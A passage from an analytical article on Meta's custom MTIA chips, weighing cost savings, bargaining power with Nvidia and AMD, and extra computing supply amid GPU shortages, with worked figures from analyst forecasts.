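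The strongest objection is that Meta might save more in other ways. AlphaSense reports that Meta expects to make its Muse assistant more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year by using smaller models, better inference software and computing capacity that is idle outside peak hours. These methods could work on GPUs too, but Meta can also combine them with cheaper chips. If software cut the cost of a task from $1 to 10 cents, hardware that was 40% cheaper would reduce it to 6 cents.

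### The case for bargaining power and extra supply

In July, Li emphasised independence from suppliers more than immediate savings. She said custom chips would provide "long-term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", which would help Meta earn more from its investments.

A small discount on GPUs could be worth almost as much as the direct savings. If MTIA replaced 18% of the chips in Bank of America's forecast, Meta would still spend about $99 billion on chips from other companies. A 5% discount on those chips would save nearly $5 billion. Meta could get that discount without using MTIA widely, as long as Nvidia and AMD believed that Meta could do so.

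There is no public evidence that Meta has received such a discount because of MTIA. Chip makers have little reason to lower their prices when demand exceeds supply. Zuckerberg said in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". If Nvidia can sell every GPU to someone else, Meta gains little bargaining power by threatening to buy fewer. AMD's GPUs may give Meta more bargaining power than MTIA does, because Zhang and colleagues found that the MI350X trained recommendation models about as fast as Nvidia's B200.

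Shortages strengthen the argument for extra supply. Meta is increasing its use of all three kinds of chip, and Digitimes concludes that Meta's own chips and those it buys are not competing with each other. If Meta cannot get enough GPUs, MTIA chips provide computing it would otherwise lack, and their value depends on what Meta can do with that computing. Zuckerberg said other companies had offered to buy computing capacity from Meta at a significant premium over what it had paid. Under Bank of America's assumptions, a gigawatt costs about $36 billion including buildings and equipment, so a 20% premium would be worth about $7 billion per gigawatt.

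MTIA increases Meta's supply of computing only if Broadcom can obtain parts that Nvidia and AMD would not have used in GPUs for Meta. MTIA 200 helped because it did not need HBM. The newer chips need HBM, advanced packaging and TSMC's most modern factories, just as GPUs do, so a shortage of any of these could delay both.

For now, a need for extra supply seems to explain the large order better than a wish for bargaining power, since Meta is buying more of every kind of chip. MTIA could also save Meta money, which would give it a reason to keep using the chips when GPUs are easier to get. If Meta kept ordering MTIA by the gigawatt after the shortage ended and GPU prices fell, that would be good evidence of savings.
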